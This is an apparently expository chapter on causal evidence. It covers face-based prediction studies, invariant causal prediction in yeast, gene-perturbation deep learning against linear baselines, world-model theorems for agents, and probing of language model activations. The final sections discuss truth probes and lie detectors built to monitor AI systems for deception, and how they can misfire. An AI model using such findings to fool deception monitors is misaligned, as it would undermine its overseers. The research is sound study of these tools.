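Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, controlled the photographs to reduce the influence of grooming. They used portraits of 591 people, mostly students aged around 22, at a private American university. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, removed their make-up with face wipes, tied back their hair with a hairband and, if necessary, shaved. They sat in a fixed position in front of a plain background and looked straight into the camera with a neutral expression.

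A newer version of VGGFace turned each portrait into 256 numbers. The participants had answered five questions about how liberal or conservative they were, and Kosinski and colleagues first removed whatever age, gender and ethnicity could predict about those answers. They then fitted a regression to all the participants but one, used it to predict the remaining person's views, and repeated this for everybody. The predictions correlated at 0.22 with the participants' answers (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30), which accounts for about 5% of the variance. Given two participants at random, the model would pick the more liberal one about 57% of the time.

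Kosinski and colleagues compare this with job interviews, which predict success at work with a correlation of about 0.20. They also claim that people could judge the portraits just as well, with a correlation of 0.21, but that figure is the highest of 15 and was probably partly luck. It comes from averaging 11 raters on the 145 portraits that had enough ratings. For a single rater, the correlation was 0.02, which was not significant. With 13 raters and 59 portraits, it was also 0.02. Averaging 11 raters can multiply the correlation for one rater by at most the square root of 11, or about 3.3, which would raise 0.02 to about 0.07.

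The result for the algorithm rests on firmer evidence, because Kosinski and colleagues also tested a version of their model on official photographs of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with whether a politician belonged to a liberal or a conservative party. The correlation was positive in each country, among men and women, and among black and white politicians. The model was trained on portraits without make-up, smiles or hairstyles, so it had little chance to learn how those things relate to politics. These results make it unlikely that the original correlation was a fluke or a quirk of one university.

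However, voters choose politicians partly for their looks, and Kosinski and colleagues cite evidence that conservative voters prefer candidates who look Republican. Some of the correlation might therefore come from voters' tastes.

### What the portraits leave unexplained

Kosinski and colleagues looked for the features behind the prediction in the 436 participants whom three assistants had all labelled "Caucasian". Liberals tended to have slightly smaller lower faces. The size of the lower face alone predicted political views with a correlation of 0.11, so it could account for only about a quarter of the variance that the full model explained. Skin and eye colour, the width-to-height ratio of the face and an automatic estimate of facial expression predicted nothing, so most of what the model used remains unidentified.

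When Kosinski and colleagues covered small squares of the portraits one at a time, the predictions changed most for squares around the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. Covering the hair or background had almost no effect. But people pluck and shape their eyebrows, and a face wipe does not undo that, so some self-presentation may have remained in the portraits despite the careful controls.

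Ancestry is probably a bigger concern. The study recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not, which Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge is simplistic. The result was the same among the "Caucasian" participants alone, so the broad division can't explain it. But that label covers people whose families came from many places, and both faces and political traditions may vary with family origin. Religion, region and social class could matter in a similar way, and controlling for a yes-or-no label would not remove any of these influences.

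Even if the model used only stable features, at least three kinds of causal route would be possible, all described by Kosinski and colleagues. First, a person's face may influence their views. For example, people with large jaws often seem dominant to others, who may treat them accordingly until they become more dominant, and dominance is associated with conservatism. Second, a common cause such as genes, hormones or upbringing may affect both face and views. Third, a person's outlook may gradually change their face through diet, drinking, sunlight or habitual expressions. These routes correspond to the three structures in the first example.

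The participants' age makes the last route less likely, since diet and expressions have had little time to mark a face at 22. Genes are a plausible common cause, because twin studies attribute more than half of the variation in both facial features and political views to genetic differences. But two heritable traits, such as height and eye colour, need not share any genes. Kosinski and colleagues argue that with so many possible mechanisms, it would be extraordinary if faces and politics had no connection. That is a fair argument for a correlation above zero, but it doesn't favour any particular mechanism.

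Different data could narrow the possible explanations. Photographs of the same people as small children would help rule out effects of adult opinions on the face. Comparing siblings who disagree about politics would remove most differences in ancestry and upbringing. Three-dimensional scans, which both Kosinski and colleagues and Calling Bullshit recommend, would reduce the remaining uncertainty about camera angle. A larger set of ordinary profile pictures would not help separate these explanations, even if it raised the accuracy.

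### Criminals and business graduates

*Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, made a much bolder claim with weaker controls. It reported that a classifier could tell Chinese criminals from other men with nearly 90% accuracy. The criminals' photographs came from police sources and the other men's came from the internet. A classifier can separate two such collections by their lighting, clothing, expressions or image processing, so the reported accuracy gives very little reason to believe that criminals have different faces.

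Using the same camera for everybody would not fully solve the problem. The label records who was convicted, and Kosinski and colleagues cite research in which a defendant's face affected the sentence. If faces also affect verdicts, a classifier could predict convictions by picking up judges' prejudices. Datta and colleagues found a similar stereotype in image models. When they asked the models for faces of people with and without a criminal record, classifiers distinguished the two groups with 71% to 87% accuracy.

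Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes a more recent project in which Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan and their colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of people who had taken a standard personality test. They used it to estimate the personalities of more than 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. The estimates predicted the graduates' salary, seniority and business school rank. The estimates had little correlation with grades or admission test scores, so they seem to add new information. Estimated extraversion was the strongest predictor of salary and seniority.

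The graduates never took a personality test. The researchers checked the network on other large datasets, but even if it measures personality moderately well there, the part of its score that predicts pay might reflect something other than personality. Employers may favour attractive people whatever their personality, and well-paid people may be more likely to hire a photographer. The studies of facial width and three-dimensional face shape give some reason for doubt, since they found at most weak links between faces and the same personality traits. A LinkedIn photograph also shows the person's expression, haircut and clothes. Datta and colleagues cite critics of this line of research, who argue that its predictions often depend on such cultural cues and not on biology.

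Guenzel and Kogan do not recommend using the scores to hire people. They warn that it could reinforce existing biases, and Guenzel adds that an employer might overlook real personal growth because it doesn't show in someone's face. If employers used the scores anyway, and applicants learned that a certain kind of smile raised their extraversion score, many would adopt it, and the smile would soon be a weaker sign of extraversion.

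## Predicting what happens when genes are switched off

Biologists can switch off a gene in a cell and measure what happens to the others, whereas nobody can go back and change a person's hormones before birth to see whether their face turns out differently. A model that correctly predicts the effects of switching off a gene gives much better evidence about causes than one that only predicts how undisturbed cells behave.

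A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell makes RNA copies of it, and researchers measure its expression by counting those copies. In a perturbation experiment, they change the activity of one or more genes. They can delete a gene (a knockout), or turn it down or up with CRISPR, a set of tools for targeting chosen stretches of DNA. In Perturb-seq, they perturb many different genes in one pool of cells and measure the RNA of each cell separately.

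Suppose a gene R activates both A and B, so a model can predict B's expression from A's in undisturbed cells. Deleting A would leave B's expression unchanged, but the model would wrongly predict a fall. If A instead activates B directly, the same model would also be right about the knockout. A correct prediction of the knockout therefore supports direct activation of B by A over activation of both genes by R.

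### Relations that survive a change of conditions

As in the L-DOPA example, a causal relation should still hold when other things change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a procedure for finding the direct causes of an outcome Y, such as the expression of one gene.

The procedure starts with data from at least two environments, such as ordinary cells and cells with various genes disturbed. We don't need to know which genes the disturbance affected, as long as it did not act directly on Y. We then regress Y on every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, and discard any set for which the coefficients or the size of the errors differ between environments. Finally, we keep only the variables that belong to all the remaining sets.

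For a small example, let A cause Y and let Y cause B:

$$Y = A + \text{noise}, \qquad B = Y + \text{noise}.$$

Both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of A is 1 in ordinary cells and 4 in disturbed cells. With plenty of data, the regressions give the following results.

| Predictors | Best prediction of Y, ordinary cells | Error variance | Best prediction of Y, disturbed cells | Error variance | Survives? |
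|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the average | 2 | the average | 5 | no |
| A | A | 1 | A | 1 | yes |
| B | 0.67B | 0.67 | 0.83B | 0.83 | no |
| A and B | 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.5 | 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.5 | yes |

B alone predicts Y better than A alone, although A causes Y and Y causes B. A and B together predict Y best, and this set also survives the change of environment. But A survives on its own too, so the intersection of the surviving sets contains only A, which the method correctly returns as the only cause. If the disturbance had affected only B, the distribution of Y would have stayed the same and the empty set would have survived. The intersection would then be empty, and the method would make no causal claim. The same happens when all the data come from a single environment, however much data there is.

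Let S* be the true set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that the method returns. Peters and colleagues prove that

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where α is the risk we accept of wrongly discarding a set, often 5%. The proof is short. S* is one of the candidate sets, and its relation to Y really is the same in every environment, so the test discards it with probability at most α. Whenever S* survives, the intersection can't contain anything outside it. The method may therefore miss causes, but it has at most a 5% chance of returning any false ones.

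This guarantee depends on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data. The standard version requires linear relations, no intervention on Y itself, and no hidden variable that affects both Y and its causes. Peters and colleagues argue that when an assumption fails, usually no set survives and the method makes no claim. Under some further conditions, the worst error is to return an indirect cause as a direct one. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* also reports simulations of 100 kinds of system. The new method's rate of false claims never exceeded 5%, while every rival method's rate reached 40% or more for some kinds of system. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100, against 54 for the rival LiNGAM.

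### The yeast test

Peters and colleagues then tried the method on the expression of 6,170 yeast genes. They had 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene. They split the strains into three groups. To predict the effects of deleting a gene, they used only the two groups that did not include that deletion, so they could check each prediction against an experiment they had not used to make it.

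A prediction counted as correct if the deletion pushed the target gene's expression into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of gene pairs meet this standard, so eight random guesses would include fewer than one correct pair on average.

The method predicted eight pairs that Peters and colleagues could check, and six were correct. If the pairs are independent, random guessing would do this well only about once in 70,000 tries. For comparison, they took the eight strongest predictions of several other methods. Two causal methods got two right each, and ranking pairs by correlation got one or two right, depending on whether the correlation included the deletion strains. None of these other methods did clearly better than guessing.

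Eight predictions is a small sample, and the success rate depends on the method's settings. When Peters and colleagues relaxed their requirement for how well a regression had to fit, the method made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. That is 43%, far above 9.2% but well below the 75% for six correct out of eight.

The method also missed nearly all of the effects. There are about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, so more than 800,000 meet the standard for an effect, and the method found six. Some of these misses were deliberate, since Peters and colleagues considered only ten candidate causes for each target and kept only results that named a single cause.

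For the six correct pairs, there is good evidence that deleting the first gene changes the second, but weaker evidence that the first acts directly on the second. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* explains that invariant causal prediction looks for direct causes, while an experiment that disturbs one variable and watches another also picks up indirect ones. The yeast test was an experiment of this kind, so a deletion that affected the second gene through five intermediate genes would still have counted as a success.

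### Deep learning against simple rules

Drug developers would like to know how every gene responds to any perturbation, including ones nobody has tried. Several groups have built neural networks to predict these responses. Some are foundation models, large networks that first learn general patterns from the RNA of millions of cells and are then trained further for a particular task.

Early results looked good. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that a network called GEARS outperformed three alternatives at predicting the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in its training data. But the alternatives were a rule that predicted no change, a simple model of gene regulation, and another network, CPA, which was not designed for unseen perturbations.

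Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared GEARS, CPA and five foundation models with better baselines. Their first test used an experiment that activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the networks on all the single activations and half the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and measured the errors on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

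One baseline predicted no change from ordinary cells. The other was additive:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the expression values after activating each gene alone and $y_0$ is the value in ordinary cells. The values are logarithms, so if activating A doubles a gene's expression and activating B triples it, the rule predicts that activating both will multiply it by six. This rule uses no data from pairs at all, yet all seven networks had substantially larger errors.

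The additive rule does well because genes rarely interact in this experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions, meaning clear departures from the additive prediction, among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. A model can therefore be very accurate without any information about how genes work together. None of the networks identified the interactions better than the rule that predicts no change. That rule can find some because two strong effects sometimes combine to produce a smaller change than their sum, and the rule always predicts a smaller change than the sum.

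The second test used three datasets to measure how well the networks predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in their training data. One baseline was the average expression across all the perturbations in the training data, which gives the same prediction whichever gene is perturbed. The other was a linear model that describes each gene and each perturbation with ten numbers. None of the networks consistently beat either baseline. In the test on pairs, the predictions of three of the foundation models hardly varied between perturbations for most genes.

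Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also gave their linear model information that the networks had learned in their general training. This helped only slightly more than random numbers would have. The linear model consistently beat everything else when its description of the perturbations came from a separate perturbation experiment. For two of the three datasets, that experiment used another type of cell. Data from interventions was much more useful here than data from millions of mostly undisturbed cells. However, the linear model was in effect given data on the same genes perturbed elsewhere, so its success shows that effects carry over from one experiment to another, not that it captured the mechanism behind them.

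### The dispute over scores

These results might seem to depend on how Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured error. Their main measure squares the error for each gene, adds the squares and takes the square root. Suppose that a knockout raises the expression of ten genes out of 1,000 by one unit each and changes nothing else. Predicting no change gives an error of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A model that gets all ten right but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 990 has an error of about 4.7. The second model gets the worse score, even though it would be far more useful to a biologist who wanted to know which genes respond.

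Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues anticipated some of this objection. In the test on pairs, they also measured the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and scored the models on only the genes that changed most. The overall result was the same. They also asked the networks' developers to check their code. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets and did not exclude perturbations that may not have worked.

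Other comparisons have had similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning methods. *Systema* reports that averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT on ten datasets. It proposes scoring models on more than the "systematic variation" between perturbed and ordinary cells. If most perturbations put cells under stress, for example, a model could score well by always predicting the usual stress response, even if it had learned nothing about individual genes.

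More recent work is less one-sided. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that several newer comparisons found measures on which foundation models beat the baselines, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to fit the intended use, which seems right, since a model could be poor at predicting exact expression levels but good at ranking possible drug targets.

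Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested only networks from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't settle how well newer ones work. Developers have begun to use baselines that are harder to beat. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* compares its model with Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model, and *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* includes averages and linear regression.

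### Doing well under every intervention

A correct prediction about one knockout favours some causal accounts over others. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that success under enough interventions can rule out all but one. Their theorem is about agents, meaning anything that uses information to make decisions, such as a doctor or an image classifier.

The agent has to make good decisions under every "local" intervention on the variables that matter, and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention might fix a variable at some value or shift it by a set amount, regardless of the other variables. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but gets no chance to practise afterwards. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment and that no single policy is best in all circumstances.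 Under these conditions, if the agent always decides optimally, an observer who knows its payoffs can reconstruct the whole causal structure behind those payoffs from its decisions alone. This holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those where the probabilities and payoffs happen to balance exactly.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take the variables X and Y from the three-structure example, and suppose that the agent is paid for guessing Y correctly. Let p be the unknown probability that Y is 1 after we set X to 1. We tell the agent that we will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. Y is then 1 with probability qp, so an optimal agent guesses 1 as long as qp is above one half. It switches to guessing 0 at

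$$q = \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If X causes Y, p is 0.8 and the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625. If Y causes X, or if a common cause drives both, p is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to guess 1 once q is below 1. We can therefore learn the effect of setting X from the agent's guesses, which we could not do from any amount of observational data on X and Y. Richens and Everitt repeat this for the other variables until they have the full causal graph and its probabilities.

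If the agent is only close to optimal, the observer gets an approximate causal model that may lack some weak links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, points out that this version needs further assumptions. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well under all these interventions.

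The theorem's conditions are demanding. With only 20 genes, each switched on, switched off or left alone, there are about 3.5 billion possible interventions, not counting mixtures of them. Networks that can't reliably predict single knockouts better than an average does fall far short of this standard, so the theorem gives no reason to think they have learned how genes regulate each other. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle a smaller set of interventions to have learned part of the causal structure, but they do not prove how much.

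The theorem is more useful for showing what training cannot achieve. If the training data are compatible with several causal structures, no learning method can guarantee good decisions under all these interventions, because we could use such decisions to work out which structure is right. More data from undisturbed cells would not remove this limit without extra assumptions about how the genes work.

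The restriction to agents whose actions don't affect their environment has since become less important, because *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do, such as a robot that moves objects around a factory.

### Achieving many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that stays in one environment but pursues many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, and its depth n is the number of steps.

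Suppose that, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.25 at a depth of 10, but only about 0.07 at a depth of 101. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the error at a depth of 101 could be about 0.015, which is more than P itself, so even a very capable agent may contain almost no information about such events.

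The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches its bet. The agent must return to state s and take action a 50 times. Before it starts, its first action commits it to betting either that at most r of the 50 attempts will lead to s′ or that more than r will. A perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is small and switches when r reaches the median number of successes. If that happens at 15, P must be about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

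Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. To reach a state in one move, an agent needs to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all such one-step goals even when its choices give no information about the value of P.

They tested the idea on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, a simplified version of their method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals. This is encouraging, although the environments people care about have far more than 20 states.

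The theorem yields a model of the effects of the agent's actions, not a full causal model. If two variables, such as the activity of two genes, always change within the same step, an agent could achieve every goal and we might still be unable to tell from its choices which one affects the other. In this respect, an agent needs more knowledge to cope with interventions on its environment than to pursue new goals.

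*World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes a more serious objection. Even a general agent is usually close to optimal only at certain crucial steps. If its performance on the goals it could reach falls short of the required standard, its behaviour can also fit an environment with different probabilities. This is underdetermination again, because an observer can't tell from the agent's choices which model is correct. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random. This makes the result's assumptions more realistic but does not answer the objection.

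The goals in the proof are also rather artificial. Betting on whether an action will succeed more than 15 times in 50 is nearly the same as estimating its probability of success, so good answers naturally reveal that probability. Real tasks are less likely to require such exact knowledge. A delivery robot might perform well with only the information that one corridor is usually clearer than another.

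Even where the theorem applies, "contain" has a weak meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass their test just as well as an agent that worked out the consequences of each action. To tell the two apart, we would have to examine how the system arrives at its choices.

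## Grammar and truth read from a language model's activations

A language model computes thousands of activations for each word it processes. For about ten years, researchers have trained probes to predict facts about a text from these numbers. They began mostly with grammar, because linguists had already labelled large collections of sentences. Many recent probes predict whether a statement is true or a model's answer is a lie, and safety researchers hope to use them to monitor AI systems. Probes of both kinds often score above 90%, but researchers needed other experiments to find out what the probes detect and whether the model uses that information.

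### Parts of speech and random labels

A word's part of speech can depend on its context. "Blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They used about 40,000 sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". The simplest probe receives the activations h at one word and computes

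$$P(\text{tag}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Ah+b).$$

A holds a row of weights and b holds a constant for each tag, and softmax turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b until the correct tags get high probabilities. On new sentences, the probe predicted the correct tag 97.2% of the time.

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag. To measure how easily a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

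| Probe | Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Random context layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

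The large multilayer probe, a small neural network, learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. For the last row, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained representations of single words but combined them using a network with random weights. A probe still reached 96.3%, so training the layers that handle context added less than one percentage point.

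A probe on ELMo's second layer predicts real tags only slightly better than a probe on the random network, but its selectivity is much higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it relies less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned about grammar. This is plausible, but high selectivity alone does not show it, because anything that makes words harder to identify also raises selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since activations may also carry information about those labels. The paper's own method reached 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the method learns little by itself.

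Researchers still use control tasks, often to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

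### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make a more basic objection. Let S be a sentence, R the activations a model computes from it, and T a grammatical property such as a word's part of speech. The mutual information I(T; S) measures how much knowing S reduces our uncertainty about T. The model computes R from S alone, and processing can't add information about T. If different sentences always produce different activations, we could also in principle work backwards from R to S, so nothing is lost either:

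$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;R)\ \ge\ I(T;S).$$

The two quantities must therefore be equal. A reversible secret code also preserves all the information about a sentence's grammar, but we would not say the code knows what a noun is. Finding that activations contain information about grammar is thus weak evidence, because the same would be true of almost any network that gives different sentences different activations, including an untrained one.

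Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make the information easier to extract, but they know of no satisfactory way to measure how easy it is. They also reject selectivity as a reason to prefer simple probes. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information available.

They tested how much context adds by comparing BERT with fastText, which assigns each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23. BERT did better than fastText at predicting part of speech in only five of eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information than a fixed list for each word, so the other six results show how hard it is to extract information with limited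 training data. BERT was better at predicting the grammatical relation between two words in all eleven languages, but by at most 12%.

A simple probe gives a better idea of what the network's next layer could easily pick up, but the best available probe is right for estimating how much information exists. Su and Zhang build this distinction into their definitions. A representation encodes a property if the two share any information, but the property is decodable only relative to a given family of probes and a tolerated error. In the earlier example, the square of M encodes M, but no probe can recover M's sign from it.

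### Turning the probe around

Grammar and word identity are correlated, so an ordinary probe has trouble separating them. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from known features of the text. They fit a regression with all the features, remove one set, and measure how much the unexplained share of the variance (1 − R²) rises.

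In BERT, removing grammatical features such as part of speech made the fit worse, even though the features of the words themselves remained. So the grammar that earlier probes had found in BERT was probably more than a by-product of word identity. Removing the word features worsened the fit more than removing the grammatical ones.

Encoding probes can also correct a misleading comparison of decoding accuracies. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but an encoding probe showed that the sounds accounted for more of the variation in the activations than the speakers did. After the model was trained further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from its top layers, but they contributed almost nothing to the encoding probe's fit. Shen and colleagues point out that their method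 is observational, so it can't show what the model does with either kind of information.

### Properties a model does not need

A model can also encode information that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help in choosing an answer. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs. A probe predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from one of the past-tense networks and 82.9% from its counterpart trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

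Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again almost the same whether or not tense was useful.

In their simplest test, Ravichander and colleagues used a network to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. A probe identified the strings containing a c at well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information. They suggest that a failed probe can be more meaningful than a successful one, because a model can't use information it lacks. But a probe can also miss information that is there if the probe is weak or the sample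 is small.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three current models pictures of simple scenes and asked whether each contained a particular object. Probes recovered nearly everything else about the scenes with close to perfect accuracy, including the number and colours of objects the question did not mention. Even the scores the models gave to possible answer words revealed some of these details. If the concern is that an attacker could extract private information, it doesn't matter whether the model used that information, as long as it can be decoded.

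### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, we can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's ability to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and then deleted the part of the activations that lay along the probe's direction w:

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

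The probe can no longer distinguish anything, since w · h′ is zero. But the property might still be readable along a different direction, so they trained a new probe, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

Before any deletion, BERT's word predictions were about 94% accurate.

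| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

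Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused. A probe finds the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process the boundary information in an earlier layer. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so BERT may use them a little in that case.

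The other results have to be compared with the random control, because BERT did worse the more directions Elazar and colleagues deleted. BERT has only 768 activations per word at each layer, and to remove grammatical relations they deleted nearly that many directions. Deleting random directions was almost as harmful. The evidence for detailed parts of speech is much stronger, because removing them lowered accuracy by 44 points more than random deletion did.

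Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT. With only six properties, that result could easily be due to chance.

Deleting one property can damage others that correlate with it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original procedure had removed other information too, and that two newer methods were more precise. When researchers gave the correct labels back to the model, its performance returned almost to normal with the newer methods but not always with the old one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness (removing all of the target property) and selectivity (leaving everything else unchanged). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, so the overall score is the harmonic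 mean of the two, a kind of average that is low if either one is low.

### Probes for truth

Success at decoding truth is more informative than success at decoding grammar. Pimentel and colleagues' theorem still applies, but a probe trained on a few thousand statements can't have learned enough geography to classify statements about cities absent from its training data. If it classifies them correctly, the information almost certainly came from the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.98 for simple statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, even though the model had been instructed to answer incorrectly.

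The more ambitious claim is that a model has a single "truth direction" that separates true from false statements of every kind. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". From layer 4 onwards the probes were almost perfect on the original statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on the negated ones was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. One explanation is that the early layers encode whether two things, such as Paris and France, belong together, and adding "not" doesn't change this. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

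*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It tested this on six topics and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but counted any AUC above 0.5, the level of chance, as successful transfer, so a probe could pass and still be far too unreliable to use.

Truth probes transfer less well to other kinds of task. In three models, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, although some tasks had more in common. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 16 models, concluded that other features confound probes that sort statements only into true and false. A probe with more than two categories transferred better.

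These results don't contradict each other if the claims are specific enough. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that "the model represents this feature as a direction" has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. In older work, researchers solved word analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" by adding and subtracting word representations. With one set of representations, this method solved 75% of the analogies in one test but less than 30% in a larger one. A truth probe that works on plain statements in layer 15 can similarly fail on other statements or at other layers.

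### What lie detectors detect

Researchers often study lies by instructing a model to deceive and comparing its activations with those from honest answers. A probe trained on this comparison might detect the instruction, or anything else that differs between the two sets, instead of the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem on 8,916 answers from three models. Half were ordinary correct answers, and for the rest the models played characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

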